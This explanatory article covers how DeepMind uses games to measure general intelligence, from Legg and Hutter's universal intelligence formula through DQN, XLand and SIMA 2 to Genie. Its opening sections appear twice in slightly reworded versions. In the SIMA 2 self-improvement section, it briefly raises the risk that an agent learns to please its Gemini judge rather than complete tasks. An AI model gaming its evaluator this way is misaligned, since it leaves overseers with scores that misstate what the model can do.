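# How Google DeepMind Measures General Capability Through Games and Simulated Environments

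## How can performance across many games measure general intelligence?

Google DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, has built and tested its systems in games since Demis Hassabis, a former game developer, founded it with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, the lab's own account of that work, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) credit games with "a critical role in understanding intelligence". The theoretical case for testing in games comes largely from Legg. In 2007, he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition of intelligence in which breadth counts for far more than skill at any single task. If they are right, a system that does fairly well at many different games gives better evidence of general intelligence than one that is unbeatable at chess.

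### Reward across all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An environment is whatever the agent acts on and gets observations from, such as a game, a simulated world or a test. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Legg and Hutter chose reward because they could not assume that a machine understands instructions. Dog trainers have the same problem, so they give treats for the right behaviour and leave the dog to work out what earns them. Training a machine to collect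 more reward by trial and error is called reinforcement learning.

Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, the player guesses whether a toss of two 50-cent coins will give no heads, one head or two heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is to always guess one, which wins half the rounds. But the player isn't told whether the coins are fair. If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, guessing two wins more often, and an agent that keeps count of the results will eventually switch to it.

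To turn the verbal definition into a number, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's reward over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

They call Υ(π) the universal intelligence of the agent. The symbols work as follows.

- π is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is one environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments whose rewards can never total more than 1.
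- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long random string almost always has high complexity, because no short program produces it.
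- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every additional bit of complexity halves it.

A test can't give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so some uneven weighting is unavoidable. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields those four numbers and then gives 58. An intelligent agent chooses the simpler pattern, so on average a test should reward agents for that choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

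An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the formula favours breadth. Suppose a specialist scores a perfect 1.0 in one environment of complexity 10 and 0 everywhere else, for a total of 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A generalist that scores only 0.5 in three environments of complexity 2, 3 and 4 gets a total of 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16), or about 0.22, which is more than two hundred times as much. Part of that gap comes from the number of environments, but more of it comes from their simplicity.

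Legg and Hutter's real example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess is a fairly complex environment, so it has little weight in their measure, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a very crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

### From a definition to a test

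Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent. The sum has infinitely many terms, and each term contains K(μ), which no algorithm can compute in general. To be certain of having found the shortest program for μ, you would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, including those that run forever without giving an answer. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, and presented Υ as a definition, leaving the construction of a test to later work.

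Legg, by then at DeepMind, took up that work with Veness. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) replaced the infinite sum with a sample. They generated random computer programs, used each one as an environment, ran the agent in it for a fixed number of cycles, and averaged the rewards. This procedure weights the environments automatically. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin toss, a particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the sample favors short programs without anyone having to compute K.

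Legg and Veness used programs in BF, a minimal language with eight symbols, and added a ninth symbol for randomness. They cut off any program that took more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle; about 90% stayed within the limit. One bit of each program determined whether the sign of all its rewards was reversed, so an agent acting at random would average zero. They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 cycles per trial, the agents ranked in the order their designers would have predicted, with random play at the bottom, several versions of Q-learning, a standard method, in the middle, and MC-AIXI at the top. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of the agent that maximises Υ in theory. On shorter trials it lost its lead because it was slow to learn. Giving it more time to plan consistently raised its score.

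So the measure can be approximated, and the approximation behaves sensibly on small agents, but the sampled environments are a problem. Very short programs produced dull worlds, and Legg and Veness found that many programs of around 30 symbols "seemed quite incomprehensible". It is hard to say what success in such an environment means, or to ask a person to try it for comparison. They discussed a richer alternative, a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, but set it aside as much harder to develop. DeepMind's later XLand, which generates 3D game worlds, is similar in spirit.

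Games offer a way around this problem. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) started from the same formula and proposed restricting its environments to games. A game's score serves as a ready-made reward. Because people learn games by playing them, the scores usually separate weak players from slightly better ones and good players from excellent ones. Games run fast on a computer, cost little, and together draw on perception, memory, planning, navigation and competition. Observers can also see what an agent is doing and compare it with a person. Legg and Hutter had deliberately avoided using humans as a yardstick, but DeepMind's 2026 framework of cognitive abilities makes that comparison central.

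The infinite sum becomes a finite one, which *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) writes as I(π) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(π), where Pᵢ is the agent's performance on task i and wᵢ is the weight the tester assigns to that task. The finite sum is easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and the weights.

Schaul and colleagues wanted the choice of games to depend partly on chance rather than entirely on people. Their test would generate new games at random from a language for describing games, much as Legg and Veness sampled programs. They argued that it would do little harm if most of these games were pointless, because all agents would fail the impossible games and solve the trivial ones, leaving the interesting games to determine the ranking. They conceded more to the objection that such a test would measure only a narrow kind of ability, which they said depends on how varied a set of games the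 language can express.

Researchers can adjust a system until it does well on a fixed list of famous games, which makes the list a weaker measure of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter describe a similar problem with defining randomness. If a sequence counted as random whenever it passed a particular list of statistical tests, somebody could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Developers usually guard against this problem with a held-out task, which they keep out of training and use only for testing.

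### Who chooses the environments?

The best-known objection to universal intelligence is that the length of the "shortest program" depends on the language it is written in. Formally, K depends on a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. An environment built out of lists has a shorter description in a language designed for handling lists than in other languages, so changing the machine changes the weights. Legg and Hutter pointed out that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines, and they expected the effect on highly capable agents to be minor. They also admitted that the relative ranking of agents can change and that nobody had found an elegant solution.

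Eight years later, Hutter helped show how badly the choice of reference machine can distort the scores. For any fixed policy, or way of behaving, however stupid, Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs an environment that acts normally while the agent follows that policy and gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. It then chooses a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description, so the measure gives it enormous weight. With choices of this kind, any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score, and AIXI, the theoretical agent that the original formula ranks highest, can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. The paper concludes that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless someone identifies a natural reference machine. Nobody has done so yet. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026)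 offers only a partial answer, a condition that any suitable class of machines would have to meet.

Legg and Veness had already given a practical reply to this objection. They accepted that perverse machines exist but bet that a simple, natural one would give sensible results. BF, the first and only machine they tried, did. The ranking also held up when they changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the order of observation and reward. Like them, I would treat this as only one encouraging data point, because all of these variants are still BF.

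## How can performance across many games measure general intelligence?

Google DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, has built and tested its systems in games since Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), the lab's own account of that work, credits games with "a critical role in understanding intelligence". The theoretical case for testing systems in games comes largely from Legg. In 2007, he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition of intelligence in which breadth counts for far more than skill at any single task. If they are right, a system that does fairly well at many different games gives better evidence of general intelligence than one that is unbeatable only at chess.

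### Reward across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An environment is whatever the agent observes and acts on, such as a game, a simulated world or a test. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter chose reward because they could not assume that a machine understands instructions. Dog trainers have the same problem, so they give treats for the right behaviour and leave the dog to work out what earns them. Training a machine to collect more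 reward by trial and error is called reinforcement learning.

Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses whether there will be no heads, one head or two heads. The guess is the action, the result of the toss is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the rounds. But the player isn't told whether the coins are fair. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing two heads wins more often, and an agent that keeps count of the results will eventually switch to that guess.

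To turn the verbal definition into a number, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's reward over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

They call Υ(π) the universal intelligence of the agent. The symbols work as follows.

- π is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is one environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments whose rewards can never total more than 1.
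- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long random string almost always has high complexity, because no short program produces it.
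- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every additional bit of complexity halves it.

Infinitely many environments cannot all receive equal weight, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58. An intelligent agent expects the simpler pattern, so a test should, on average, reward agents for doing so. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the definition.

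The formula favours agents that do well in many environments, especially simple ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a specialist scores a perfect 1.0 in one environment of complexity 10 and 0 everywhere else. Its total is 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A generalist scores 0.5 in three environments of complexity 2, 3 and 4. Its total is 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16), or about 0.22, more than two hundred times as much. Most of that gap comes from the simplicity of the generalist's environments rather than their number, and critics have criticised the formula for weighting simplicity so heavily.

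Legg and Hutter's real-life example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue can only play chess, which carries little weight in the sum, so they rank it below a very crude learning program that only keeps a table of which action has led to reward after which observation.

### From a definition to a test

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent. The sum has infinitely many terms, and each contains K(μ), which no algorithm can compute in general, because confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does, including those that never finish. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this. They presented a definition and left the construction of a test to later work.

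Legg, by then at DeepMind, took up that work himself. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) replaced the infinite sum with a sample. They generated random computer programs, used each one as an environment, ran the agent in it for a fixed number of cycles, and averaged the rewards. This procedure weights the environments without anyone having to compute K. If a coin toss decides each bit of a program, a particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each short program turns up far more often than each long one.

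Legg and Veness used programs in BF, a minimal language with eight symbols, and added a ninth symbol for randomness. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle; about 90% stayed within the limit. One bit of each program determined whether the sign of all its rewards was reversed, so an agent acting at random would average zero. They tested a handful of agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 cycles per trial, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected, from random play at the bottom, through several versions of a standard method called Q-learning, to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of the agent that maximises Υ in theory. MC-AIXI did relatively worse on shorter trials because it was slow to learn. Giving it more planning effort consistently raised its score.

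An approximation is therefore possible and gives sensible results for small agents, but the sampled environments are a problem. Very short programs produced dull environments, and Legg and Veness found that many programs of around 30 symbols "seemed quite incomprehensible". Success in such environments is hard to interpret, and it is hard to ask people to attempt them for comparison. Legg and Veness discussed a richer alternative, a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, but did not pursue it because it would be much harder to develop. DeepMind's later XLand, which generates 3D game worlds, takes a similar approach.

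Games offer a way around this. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed restricting the same formula's environments to games. A game already has a score, which can serve as the reward. Because people learn games by playing them, the scores usually separate weak players from slightly better ones, and good players from excellent ones. Games run fast on a computer, cost little, and together involve perception, memory, planning, navigation and competition. Observers can also see what an agent is doing and compare it with a person. Legg and Hutter had deliberately avoided this human comparison, but it is central to DeepMind's 2026 framework of cognitive abilities.

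The infinite sum becomes a finite one. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) writes it as I(π) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(π), where Pᵢ is the agent's performance on task i and wᵢ is the task's weight. This sum is easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights.

Schaul and colleagues wanted to reduce human influence over the choice of games. Their test would draw new games at random from a language for describing games, much as Legg and Veness drew programs. They answered the objection that most random games would be pointless by arguing that such games do little harm. Every agent fails the impossible games and every minimally intelligent agent solves the trivial ones, so the interesting games determine the ranking. They conceded more to the objection that the test would measure only a narrow kind of ability, saying that this depends on the variety of games the language can express.

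A fixed library of famous games is a weaker test than this because researchers can adjust a system until it does well on those games. Legg and Hutter explain the problem using randomness. If a random sequence were defined as one that passes a particular list of statistical tests, somebody could build a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. Developers usually guard against such tuning with a held-out task, which they keep out of training and use only for testing.

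### Who chooses the environments?

The best-known objection to universal intelligence is that the length of the "shortest program" depends on the language it is written in. Formally, K depends on a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. An environment built out of lists has a shorter description in a language designed for handling lists than in other languages, so changing the machine changes the weights given to environments. Legg and Hutter pointed out that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines, and they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor. They also admitted that the relative ranking of agents can change and that nobody had found an elegant solution.

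Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly the choice of reference machine can distort the measure. They take any fixed, computable policy, however poor, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but never gives any reward after the first deviation. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description, which gives it enormous weight in the score. With choices of this kind, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI, the theoretical agent that the original formula ranks highest, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" without a natural reference machine. Researchers are still looking for one, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial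 answer by giving a condition that any suitable class of machines would have to meet.

Legg and Veness had already given a practical reply to an earlier version of the objection. They accepted that perverse machines exist but bet that a simple, natural one would give sensible results. BF, the first and only machine they tried, did so. The results also held when they changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the order of observation and reward. They called this a single data point, which seems fair because every variant was a version of BF.

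The weighting toward simple environments has also drawn criticism. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Schaul and colleagues had earlier defended the weighting, arguing that complex games far outnumber simple ones and so still carry substantial weight together, and that one may reasonably doubt the general intelligence of a maths genius who cannot tie a shoelace. The BF sample gives the first argument some support because, although almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, a significant share had 20 or more.

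Using a library of games keeps this arbitrariness, because someone must choose the games instead of a reference machine, but outsiders can at least inspect that choice. Legg and Hutter now seem comfortable with restricting the set of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report they co-wrote, still uses the 2007 measure to ground its notion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it places at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The report adds that this use "is not literal", and that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of human interest. Commercial video games are one such limited set, biased toward games that people enjoyed enough to buy.

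### Forty-nine Atari games

DeepMind's first collection of test games was the catalogue of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In 2013 Marc Bellemare, Veness and colleagues published the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs the console's games on a modern computer. A program sends it joystick moves and receives the screen image and the score, so each game becomes an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) described a DeepMind system that learned seven of these games from raw pixels, outperformed all earlier methods on six and surpassed a human expert on three.

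The full version appeared in *Nature* in February 2015, by Volodymyr Mnih and 18 co-authors, including Legg, Veness and Hassabis. It covered 49 games and cited the 2007 definition. The system, the Deep Q-Network or DQN, is a neural network that takes in the last few screen images and puts out one number for each joystick action. That number, written Q(s, a), estimates how many points the agent will go on to collect if it takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards, with later points counting for somewhat less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number and now and then a random one. After each move the training procedure compares the estimate with a target:

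target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The procedure then adjusts the network to shrink the gap between estimate and target. Over millions of moves, the estimates for earlier actions come to reflect the distant rewards they led to.

Two techniques keep training stable. The first, experience replay, stores past moves and trains the network on random samples of them, so that it does not learn from long runs of nearly identical frames. Disabling it made performance much worse, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. The second is a copy of the network that supplies the targets and is updated only periodically. Without it, every adjustment to the network would also shift the targets.

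Points in Pong and points in Space Invaders are not comparable, so Mnih and colleagues rescaled each result. The human-normalised score puts random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, DQN averaged 401.2 points, the tester 31.8 and random play 1.7. The normalised score is 100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,327%. The agent found the best strategy, which is to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it.

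Results across the whole set were more mixed. DQN beat earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 games and reached at least 75% of the human score on 29, according to *Nature DQN*, an unsigned set of notes on the paper. It fell below even this lenient bar on the other 20. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero. The player has to get past ladders, a rope and a moving skull to reach a key before earning any points, and an agent that explores by occasional random moves almost never gets that far. Without any reward, it has nothing to learn from. An average can hide such a failure completely, since DQN's mean across Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge is over 660% of the human score.

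Mnih and colleagues kept the wide range of environments from Legg and Hutter's theory but also departed from its formula by weighting every game equally. Many Atari cartridges held 4 kilobytes, or about 33,000 bits. Even if a tenth of that were enough to describe a game, the formula would give it a weight of around 2^(−3,300) on a simple reference machine, and perfect play on all 49 games would not noticeably change Υ.

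Mnih and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and settings for every game, but trained a separate network from scratch for each one. When Moufarek and Bolton write that DQN "learned to play 49 different games", DQN therefore refers to the learning method rather than a single trained network. The network that mastered Breakout could not play Pong. The result can still count under the 2007 definition, because the agent in that definition learns in each environment it enters. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that AIXI is a learning algorithm and should be compared with an architecture and its training procedure, not with a trained model. Read this way, the Atari paper provides evidence for a general learning method, but little evidence about whether any single trained system is general.

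This defence has a weakness, though. Legg and Hutter's sum counts reward from the first cycle, so an agent that learns slowly scores lower, whereas DQN's scores were measured after training. Brenden Lake and colleagues raised this problem in 2017, calculating that DQN had trained on each game for about 924 hours of play, almost 500 times the practice of the human tester. They added that a person could switch at once to a new aim in the same game, such as getting the lowest possible score, while DQN would need retraining. Also in 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious tested A3C, a later DeepMind algorithm, on versions of Breakout with small changes, such as a slightly raised paddle or an added wall. Its scores collapsed on changes that a human player would barely notice, so high scores on the original game were poor evidence of skill even on close variants.

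In those years DeepMind's most famous results came from playing a few games very well. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi with a single algorithm, MuZero learned to play without being given the rules, and AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019. Each trained player ranks near Deep Blue on Legg and Hutter's scale, although the algorithms' widening range of use is a modest kind of generality.

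DeepMind returned to testing breadth in 2020 with Agent57, the first system to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of an enlarged Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge. Agent57 earns an extra, internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it can learn even when the game score stays at zero. It also trains a family of strategies, some adventurous and some cautious, and a controller chooses among them based on which have been scoring well. These methods removed the failures that average scores used to hide, but Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play at normal speed, to pass the human benchmark on the last game. DeepMind also still trained it from scratch for each game and tested it on that same game.

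## Do agents carry their skills into worlds they were not trained in?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that a system's score at a known task is a poor measure of its intelligence. Even a system that learns very badly will end up playing well if developers give it enough training data or build in enough knowledge by hand. This objection applies to most of the game results DeepMind had published by then, and clearly to DQN's Atari scores, which took hundreds of hours of practice at each game. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed.

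*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence. Even this weaker claim counts against testing agents only on the games they practised.

Held-out tasks are the usual way to check that an agent's skill at a game doesn't come from training on that game. The skill may still come from training on a very similar game, and a good score doesn't show how quickly the agent learned. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, measures learning speed by counting the actions an agent needs to solve an environment it has never seen and comparing the count with a human's. DeepMind's held-out tests mostly measure success instead, so what they show about transfer depends heavily on how different the test worlds are from the training worlds.

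### XLand and its generated games

DeepMind's first large attempt to test this was XLand, a 3D environment in which software generates the tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes each task as a combination of a world, a game and a set of co-players.

The world is a walled landscape of tiles at different heights, some joined by ramps, with coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs scattered across it. Even a nine-by-nine grid of tiles allows more than 10^16 layouts. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three seconds.

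The game gives each player a goal made of simple statements about the world, joined by "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is "I see my opponent" and the hider's is "my opponent does not see me". A player earns one point for every time step in which its goal is true, and a match lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. About 200 basic statements can be combined to make more than 10^37 different two-player games. The agent sees the world in the first person and receives its own goal, but not its reward or anyone else's goal.

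Co-players range from agents that never move to well-trained opponents, and they can change a task completely. If the goal is to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere and a rival runs off with the purple one, the agent's sensible choice is the yellow one.

Most tasks drawn at random from such a space teach an agent little, because they are too easy or too hard for it. The training process therefore tests candidate tasks on the agent and keeps those of suitable difficulty, so the tasks change as the agent improves. Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents this way and adjusted the selection rules to keep the whole population improving. Each new generation began by imitating earlier agents. Selecting tasks worked much better than drawing them uniformly.

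Raw scores from different XLand games, like those from different Atari games, were not comparable, and nobody knows the best possible total for each XLand game. Stooke and colleagues divided an agent's score for each goal by the best score that any mixture of their trained agents could achieve. They then sorted these normalised scores from worst to best and reported every percentile from 0 to 50. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at every percentile and better at one or more.

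DeepMind avoided a plain average because it can favour a specialist over a generalist. In an invented example, a specialist scores a perfect 1.0 on 45% of tasks and 0 on the rest, while a generalist scores 0.3 on everything. The specialist has the higher average, but its percentiles are 0 up to the median, so the generalist ranks above it. Percentiles like these would also have revealed DQN's zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Their weakness is that scores are normalised against DeepMind's own agents. A score of 1.0 matches the best of those agents so far, which may perform well below what a person could do.

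The test set combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven co-players each, for 11,746 tasks. After training on about 700,000 games, the final agent earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve. This is a weak standard, because an agent can meet it by satisfying the goal for one step out of 900. The test tasks also had the same physics, controls and types of object as the training tasks.

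The 42 hand-made tasks, also kept out of training, were a harder test because many were of kinds that the generator almost never produces. The agent played Hide and Seek, Capture the Flag and Tag well without having practised them. It often experimented until it recognised that it had met its goal. Stooke and colleagues describe habits like this as generally applicable rather than optimal for any particular task.

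In the fine-tuning experiment, another 100 million steps of training on a new task could still improve the agent's score drastically, while a network trained from scratch often failed completely. The agent had clearly learned something reusable from its broad training. But at 900 steps per two minutes, 100 million steps is about five months of continuous play, and Chollet's objection is that people don't need that much practice.

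In DeepMind's follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), an agent called AdA attempted 30 held-out, hand-made tasks several times each. Its median score rose over the first few trials at least as steeply as that of human players. This comes closer than any other held-out test in this line of work to measuring what Chollet asked for, although AdA had first practised on a vast number of related tasks.

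### SIMA in commercial games

DeepMind's generator can produce only the variety that its designers thought to include. For its next project, the lab used games that other studios had made for human players. SIMA, short for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent, sees the screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind (2024) said that the aim was to follow instructions in ordinary language across many games, rather than to achieve high scores. The first version learned more than 600 skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, according to *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of its successor. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reported that some basic skills carried over to games outside the training set, but many others did not.

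The SIMA Team (2025) rebuilt the agent around Gemini, Google's family of language models, and described it in the technical report *SIMA 2*. The new agent, also called SIMA 2, is a small Gemini model, Flash-Lite, that takes in video frames and an instruction and writes text. Software converts this text into key presses and mouse movements. The agent can also write out its reasoning or talk to the user. When asked to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it reasons that this means the red house and walks there.

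Most of the agent's training data came from people playing the games. In one set-up, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so the instructions came before the actions. The larger Gemini Pro then added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good examples. After the agent learned to imitate this material, reinforcement learning rewarded it for completing tasks that software could check.

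In research environments, the team could read from the simulation whether an agent had completed a task. Commercial games don't give outsiders access to this information, such as whether a player has just picked up a mushroom, so the team's software looked for on-screen text that signals success. Where that was impossible, five people watched each video and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

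Across the ten training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the original SIMA and nearly as often as experienced human players. The humans had the same time limits, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them. SIMA 2 nearly matched people at handling objects but was further behind in gathering resources and in combat. Hunting a deer in the Viking game Valheim, for instance, requires creeping up from downwind and then reacting in a split second.

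Chollet's objection applies fully to these results because the agent's competence in these environments came from practice. In the SIMA Team's control experiment, Flash-Lite without gameplay training completed only 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks in the same environments, and the larger Gemini Pro, also without it, completed 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. The training also made the model worse at other tasks. In relative terms, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a coding benchmark, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower on science questions. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, but losing nearly a fifth of its science score seems more than minor for an agent presented as a generalist.

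The better evidence comes from two held-out games, Minecraft and ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village. For Minecraft, the team used 50 types of task from the MineDojo benchmark, each with 15 starting configurations. SIMA 2 beat the original SIMA by more than ten percentage points in both games. In Minecraft, the original SIMA managed only two types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26. That figure counts types of task, so the share of individual attempts that succeeded may be well below half.

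These scores are low, but people new to the games also failed most of the tasks they tried. The SIMA Team recruited players who had general gaming experience but had never played either game, gave them written instructions on the controls, and scored their first attempts on a sample of the tasks. The players succeeded on roughly 32% of tasks in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. The team concluded that the agent is approaching the level of a human newcomer, but warned against reading too much into the comparison, since people tended to run out of time and the agent tended to explore badly.

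The team had to use first attempts for the human baseline because people learned so fast that after two or three tasks they no longer counted as beginners. The comparison therefore leaves out the ability Chollet wanted to measure, learning quickly, which the humans were plainly good at.

Minecraft and ASKA are not entirely new to SIMA 2. The internet is full of Minecraft guides and videos, and the SIMA Team chose the game partly to see whether SIMA 2 could use Gemini's knowledge of it. Gemini is likely to know less about ASKA, which came out only in June 2024. But ASKA shares gathering, crafting and combat with the training games, one of which, Valheim, is also about Viking survival. The Gunk, a dark, story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction tool, differs more from the training games. SIMA 2 got through its first 15 to 20 minutes, with a person telling it what to do at each stage.

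Julian Togelius, who co-wrote the 2011 proposal to measure intelligence through games, called SIMA 2 an interesting result. He said in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that previous attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded, and that playing in real time from images alone is "hard mode". The evidence from ASKA and Minecraft suggests that skills transfer between commercial games, though at a modest success rate and mostly between similar games.

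### Learning from its own play

SIMA 2 can also keep learning in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes a task that seems achievable in the current situation. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team then trains the agent on its scored attempts and repeats the cycle. The first model can also propose more tasks of the kinds the agent does poorly on.

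In ASKA, the team first tried this with a fixed list of tasks, such as picking berries, putting out a campfire or opening a menu. The initial agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After repeated rounds, it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average score rose above that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

This result is open to doubt because the same kind of judge supplied both the training signal and the final score. An agent trained this way may learn to do whatever the judge scores highly, even where the judge is wrong. The team had tuned the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of videos. A second experiment is more convincing because its result can be checked without relying on Gemini's scores. After training on tasks that Gemini proposed, the agent followed a person's instructions through ASKA's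 sequence of buildings and tools, and built a shelter within an hour. The earlier agents did not get nearly as far.

This kind of learning is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than a single attempt at a new game is. However, the SIMA Team plotted improvement by round of training, and measuring efficiency would require knowing how much play went into each round.

### Worlds generated by Genie

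Studios release a limited number of games, and each new one is costly to license and prepare. DeepMind's Genie project tries to remove this limit with a world model, which predicts or generates how an environment responds to actions. *Genie* (2024) describes the original model, which learned from video alone, without any record of the controls, and inferred the available actions from how the images changed. It produced about one frame per second and had a memory of only 16 frames. Later that year, Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a possible source of limitless new worlds for training and evaluating agents.

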